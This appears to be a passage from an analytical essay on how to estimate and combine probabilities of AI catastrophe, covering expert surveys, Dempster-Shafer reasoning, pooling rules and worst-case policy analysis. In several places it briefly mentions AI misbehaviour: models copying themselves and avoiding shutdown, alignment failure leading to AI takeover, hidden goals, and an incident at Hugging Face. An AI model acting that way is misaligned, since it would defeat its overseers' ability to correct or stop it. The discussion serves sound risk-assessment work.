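| 0.9 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.009 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.0027 | 333 | 0.25 |

The top row gives the sceptics' initial estimate and the bottom row gives the concerned group's. So a disagreement about b could explain the whole gap, but only if the concerned participants thought there was just a 1 in 370 chance that someone would come up with such a good argument for a false conclusion of this kind. That seems too low, because many clever people look for arguments about the future, and the persuasive ones spread whether or not they are sound.

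A higher shared prior wouldn't help. If both groups had started at 0.02, this argument could not have taken the sceptics below 0.018, since b can't exceed 1, so they would have needed other evidence against H. More likely, the groups' priors differ too, as their different starting assumptions suggest. If the concerned participants' prior was 0.02 and the sceptics' was 0.001, the concerned participants would need b to be only about 1 in 18.

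A reader might accept the shared prior of 0.001 but be unable to decide whether b is 0.9 or 0.0027, and so give each value a weight of one half. The average of b is then 0.45, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and her credence should be 0.002. Averaging the credences for the two values of b, 0.001 and 0.25, would give about 0.13, which is too high because it keeps the weights equal after she has seen the argument. If b were 0.0027, an argument like this would almost certainly not exist, because H is so improbable on her prior. Its existence is therefore strong evidence that persuasive arguments are easy to come by.

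A reader commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil weighed an argument of this kind in two stages. The reader first multiplied five probabilities: that people build human-level AI (95%), that they build powerful agents before it is easy to align them (65%), that alignment then fails (20%), that the AI is able to take over (50%), and that no well-behaved AI stops it (15%). The product is about 1%. Changing the last three figures to 50%, 80% and 50% raises it to about 12%, so moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

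The reader then lowered the estimate to perhaps 1 in 10,000, because the argument resembles the thinking of doomsday cults and detailed predictions about the distant future have a bad record. In effect, the reader judged b to be high. This is a reasonable kind of adjustment, but it reduces the odds by a factor of 100, and the reader has to check that the five figures don't already include some of the same doubts. Another commenter objected that there are many routes to catastrophe, so multiplying the steps of one route understates the total. The commenter also thought that listing possible biases couldn't replace examining the argument, since one could list biases in the other direction too.

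The participants in the Institute's study looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory. An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration, but its apparent motive makes it weak evidence of a lasting hidden goal.

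### What the surveys ask

More recent surveys give very different figures, partly because they cover different outcomes. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The experts put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

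AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median probability that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%. The mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes another study, in which 272 experts considered 24 types of risk. They counted an outcome as a catastrophe if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or very severe damage to democracy or privacy.

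| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 2% |
| AI Impacts | AI causes extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | 10% (median) |
| The study described by IDM | A catastrophe on the looser definition by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

These figures needn't all contradict each other, because they describe different harms. People could permanently lose control of their future without mass deaths, and $100 billion in losses is far less serious than either. But some estimates do conflict. In September 2026 the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't consistently put the chance that AI will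 kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%.

Forecasts can depend on how a question is worded, even when the outcomes sound almost the same. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The equivalent date for being able to automate every occupation was 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey's authors can't fully explain the difference. If researchers' answers to such similar questions can differ by 56 years, we shouldn't read much into the difference between an estimate of 5% and one of 10%.

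The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 both groups raised their expectations of AI's overall impact. A greater impact could be good or bad, so this doesn't by itself imply a greater risk of catastrophe.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts disagree partly because a single probability mixes up several questions. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a disaster.) He asks how confident someone should be that a six-sided die will land on a star if one side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three.

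Lohn gives three answers. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. A third of the visible sides have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability. In the theory that Glenn Shafer developed from Arthur Dempster's work, the first number is the "belief" in a star, a technical term for the strength of the evidence for a claim. The second is the "plausibility" of a star, which is 1 minus the belief in its negation. The gap between them, here 3/6, measures ignorance.

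Lohn therefore wants experts to give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, their certainty that there won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He converts them to a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3. This assumes that the unseen sides are starred in the same proportion as the visible ones. If each unseen side were equally likely to be starred or blank, the probability would be 5/12, so converting the three numbers to a probability requires a further assumption about what is unknown.

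The same probability can come from very different triplets. A concerned forecaster who says 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which represents full knowledge, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which represents almost none. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group might have equal belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which his formula converts to 0.001 and 0.25. The groups would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is. Nobody asked them for triplets, though, and Lohn thinks their actual arguments suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe.

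This method can also represent a witness of uncertain reliability without a complete set of likelihoods. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, belief in his guilt is 0.8 and belief in his innocence is 0. The remaining 0.2 counts as ignorance, because an unreliable witness's accusation isn't evidence of guilt or innocence. A Bayesian would also need a prior probability of guilt and the rates at which an unreliable witness accuses the guilty and the innocent.

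### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A says 15% and expert B says 20%. (Lohn chose high numbers to make the arithmetic easy.) If each means that the rest of their confidence is in there being no catastrophe, we multiply their figures:

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

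The total conflict is 0.29. Dempster's rule, used here to combine two sources rather than to update a range, discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so the belief in catastrophe and its plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

If A and B instead mean that the rest of their confidence represents pure ignorance, their statements don't conflict. The combined evidence fails to establish a catastrophe only if the evidence from both experts fails to, so belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32, and plausibility is 1. The same two statements, "15%" and "20%", can therefore lead to a belief of 0.03 or 0.32 depending on what the experts meant, which is a good reason to ask them.

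It may seem odd that Dempster's rule turns 15% and 20% into about 4%. Lohn explains that the result is right if each expert has independent evidence against a catastrophe. He also notes that it matches the result of Bayes' rule, with ignorance in effect treated as a prior of 0.5. An expert who began at 0.5 and ended at 0.15 must have found evidence against a catastrophe. But an expert who began at 0.01 and ended at 0.15 must have found evidence for one. If both began with the same prior and their evidence is independent, the Bayesian formula is

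combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / prior odds

| Prior that both experts started from | Combined credence in catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 |

Even if we know the experts' conclusions and that their evidence is independent, we also need to know their initial credences. We can tell how strong their evidence was only from how much it changed those credences.

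Experts on AI have mostly read the same arguments, so their opinions aren't independent. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which in its simplest form takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. This gives 0.17 for A and B. The same method gives about 0.018 for the initial medians of the sceptical and concerned groups, whereas their ordinary average is about 0.13. Neither figure is evidence of which group is right about the arguments.

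Lohn concedes that having several rules with different results is an important shortcoming, and that some combinations are paradoxical. In an example of the kind made famous by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% sure that AI will cause no harm and gives 1% to moderate harm. Another is 99% sure of extinction and also gives 1% to moderate harm. Dempster's rule makes moderate harm certain, because it is the only outcome that neither expert excludes. Lohn also accepts that experts who can't estimate a probability well may be no better at estimating the strength of the evidence, which they have had less practice doing. He values the method mainly as a way to think and communicate about risk, rather than for its accuracy.

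Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of this theory, agrees that it offers a rich language for describing evidence, but he argued in 1990 that it is a poor method for updating beliefs and making decisions. For example, the traveller risked a sure loss by following Dempster's rule. Policymakers could avoid this problem by using Lohn's extra questions to find out what experts mean, and then updating by another method.

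### Whether such estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use these probabilities to make decisions. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable model, as astronomers do when they use the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no such model exists for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

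Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't help us judge forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second might say 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Yet the two would score almost the same, because few events are that improbable and each adds very little to the difference. Being 95% sure of telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

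Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong one against trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It is weaker against an estimate of 25%, because a person who regularly gave 25% to events that almost never happen would soon have a visibly poor record. But it is hard to find enough questions similar to the one about catastrophe. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions from an earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk. The Institute now also publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks and says the models are approaching superforecasters in accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies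 to the models' records too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. In a 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say the estimates have become no more rigorous. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI progress, but they doubt that success at forecasting progress shows skill at estimating the risk of extinction.

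A more theoretical objection is that even perfect Bayesians may not come to agree about AI risk as evidence accumulates. Astronomers with different initial opinions about an asteroid will come to agree as they track it, because they agree about what the observations mean. With AI, one theory may predict that hidden goals will lead to disaster, and another that companies and governments will keep AI safe, while both predict everything that has happened so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between the theories is then 1, and more evidence of the same kind won't change anyone's relative credence in them. People may even update in opposite directions. If a model finds thousands of software flaws, some people will think disaster is more likely because the model could hack systems, while others will think it is less likely because the model could help defend them.

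A year without a catastrophe is slight evidence against the concerned group's view. If we spread a 25% risk evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, ten years without a catastrophe are about 4% less probable than if there were no risk. At that rate, the evidence would take far too long to settle the dispute. But not all evidence is this weak. People who disagree about AI also disagree about computer science, economics and politics, where evidence is plentiful, and the participants in the Institute's study named some events that would change their minds. A practical response is to look for early warning signs that both sides have agreed in advance how to interpret.

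### When the highest estimates dominate the average

Averaging causes a different problem when uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude. In one thought experiment, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. The cosmologist says he has no idea, but when pressed he gives a 1% weight to each power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ up to 1. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the journalist calculates the average and reports the cosmologist's estimate as 1 in 230. About 90% of that average comes from the 1% of his weight on probabilities between 0.1 and 1.

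Bates similarly warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty about AI risk spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone assigns 4% credence to a theory on which the probability of catastrophe is 0.9, and 96% to theories on which it is 0.001. The average is 0.037. Nearly all of it comes from a theory she thinks is probably false, and none of the theories gives a probability close to 0.037.

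Even so, 0.037 is the right credence for her if those are her weights, just as the traveller's credence had to be an average over the possible likelihoods. If the cosmologist doesn't want to bet at 1 in 230, he should reconsider whether he really gives a 1% weight to probabilities above 0.1. His average depends on the lower limit, as it did with the traveller's logarithmic weighting. It would have been about 1 in 23 with a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰, and about 1 in 2,300 with a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He may also know something his weights don't reflect. Most detailed stories about things nobody has observed are false, which is a reason to give the high probabilities less weight.

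The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks refusing to give a number is worse, because it effectively gives a risk zero weight. He argues that we can often know that some positive estimate is better than zero even if we don't know which. He also warns against reasoning only from the theory that seems most likely. Suppose we give one theory a 99% probability and another 1%, and a safety programme would save 1,000 lives if the first is true and a billion if the second is. Its expected benefit is about 10 million lives, almost all of it from the less likely theory. A critic therefore has to show that the less likely theory has a negligible probability, not just that it is probably false.

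David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticized such arguments in his writing, replies that people need an argument for assigning the 1%. People can invent endless theories with enormous stakes, and one of his examples is that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols forever. These theories can't all have a probability of 1%, and he thinks most deserve almost none. In the invented example, lowering the weight from 1% to one in a billion reduces the less likely theory's contribution from 10 million lives to one.

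Yetter-Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works and that his figures were only illustrations. He also denies that his critics' low priors are the default that everyone else must argue against. He and his critics each seem partly right. An unlikely theory can dominate a decision, as Yetter-Chappell says, but someone who can't say whether its probability is 1% or one in a billion doesn't yet know whether it should dominate theirs.

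His claim that refusing to quantify a risk amounts to assigning it zero credence is too strong, though. A person's decisions may reveal only that her credence is below some threshold, and if she has a range of credences, as the traveller did, they may not reveal even that. But a government can't avoid deciding, so a minister who says the risk is unknowable should still explain how that led to the policy.

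### Preparing for the worst in AI policy

Suppose a government has to decide whether to build advanced AI or restrict it. In invented units, building gains 10 if there is no catastrophe and loses 100 if there is one, while restricting gains 0. Building is then better if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.09, so the sceptics would build and the concerned group wouldn't. If a catastrophe lost 10,000 instead, the threshold would be 0.001, which is the sceptics' own estimate. Some sceptics in the Institute's study said that a 1% risk was high, so people with very different estimates may support the same policy.

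Now suppose the government keeps the whole range from 0.001 to 0.25, leaves the loss at 100, and follows the worst-case rule. Building has a worst expected value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100, or −17.5, so the government should restrict AI. But this isn't a general argument for caution, because it considers a worst case only for building, and restricting AI has unknown consequences too. Without advanced AI, some other disaster that AI would have prevented, such as a pandemic, might occur. Or rivals might build the technology anyway and take fewer precautions.

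Let the probability of a preventable disaster be anywhere up to 0.2, with a loss of 100. Let the risk from a rival's AI be up to 0.3, with no benefit to the government if all goes well. Finally, suppose the government's own decision to build might start a race that raises the risk from building to as much as 0.4. Each row adds one more of these possibilities to the ones above it:

| Possibility added | Worst value of building | Worst value of restricting | The rule favours |
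| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from the government's own AI | −17.5 | 0 | Restricting |
| Another disaster that AI would have prevented | −17.5 | −20 | Building |
| Rivals who build less carefully | −17.5 | −30 | Building |
| A race that building would start | −34 | −30 | Restricting |

The result of the worst-case rule therefore depends on which unknowns someone has thought of and how bad a case they have imagined for each, so the rule doesn't inherently favour caution. People can skew the result towards restrictions by leaving out the forgone benefits, or against them by leaving out the race.

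Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice about inexpensive measures with other benefits, but as a general test it rejects any policy that isn't worthwhile at the lowest estimate, just as the worst-case rule rejects any that isn't worthwhile at the highest. A costly restriction would fail the test even if nearly all the range were above 0.09. One reader of AI Snake Oil asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Another complained that the essay ignored the possibly enormous costs of restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk, but as the first reader pointed out, it is hard to be confident of that while holding that nobody can estimate the risk.

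The published estimates also don't measure what a policy would achieve. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about how governments and companies will respond. Six of the concerned participants in the Institute's study lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger. Citing those lower estimates as a reason to pay less attention would be circular. To compare two policies, a government needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe under each, and the surveys don't provide these.

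In the invented example, what rivals would do matters most. Suppose a rival's AI would carry 1.2 times the risk p of building carefully, setting aside the other disasters and the race. If rivals are certain to build, restricting is worse for every value of p, because the government would face more danger and get none of the benefits. If rivals are certain to hold back, the threshold of 0.09 applies again. A government also has more reason to prepare for the worst from rivals than from an unknown probability, because rivals respond to its decisions. But it can influence rivals, for example by negotiating an agreement that each side can check, whereas it may never find out whether p was 0.001 or 0.25.
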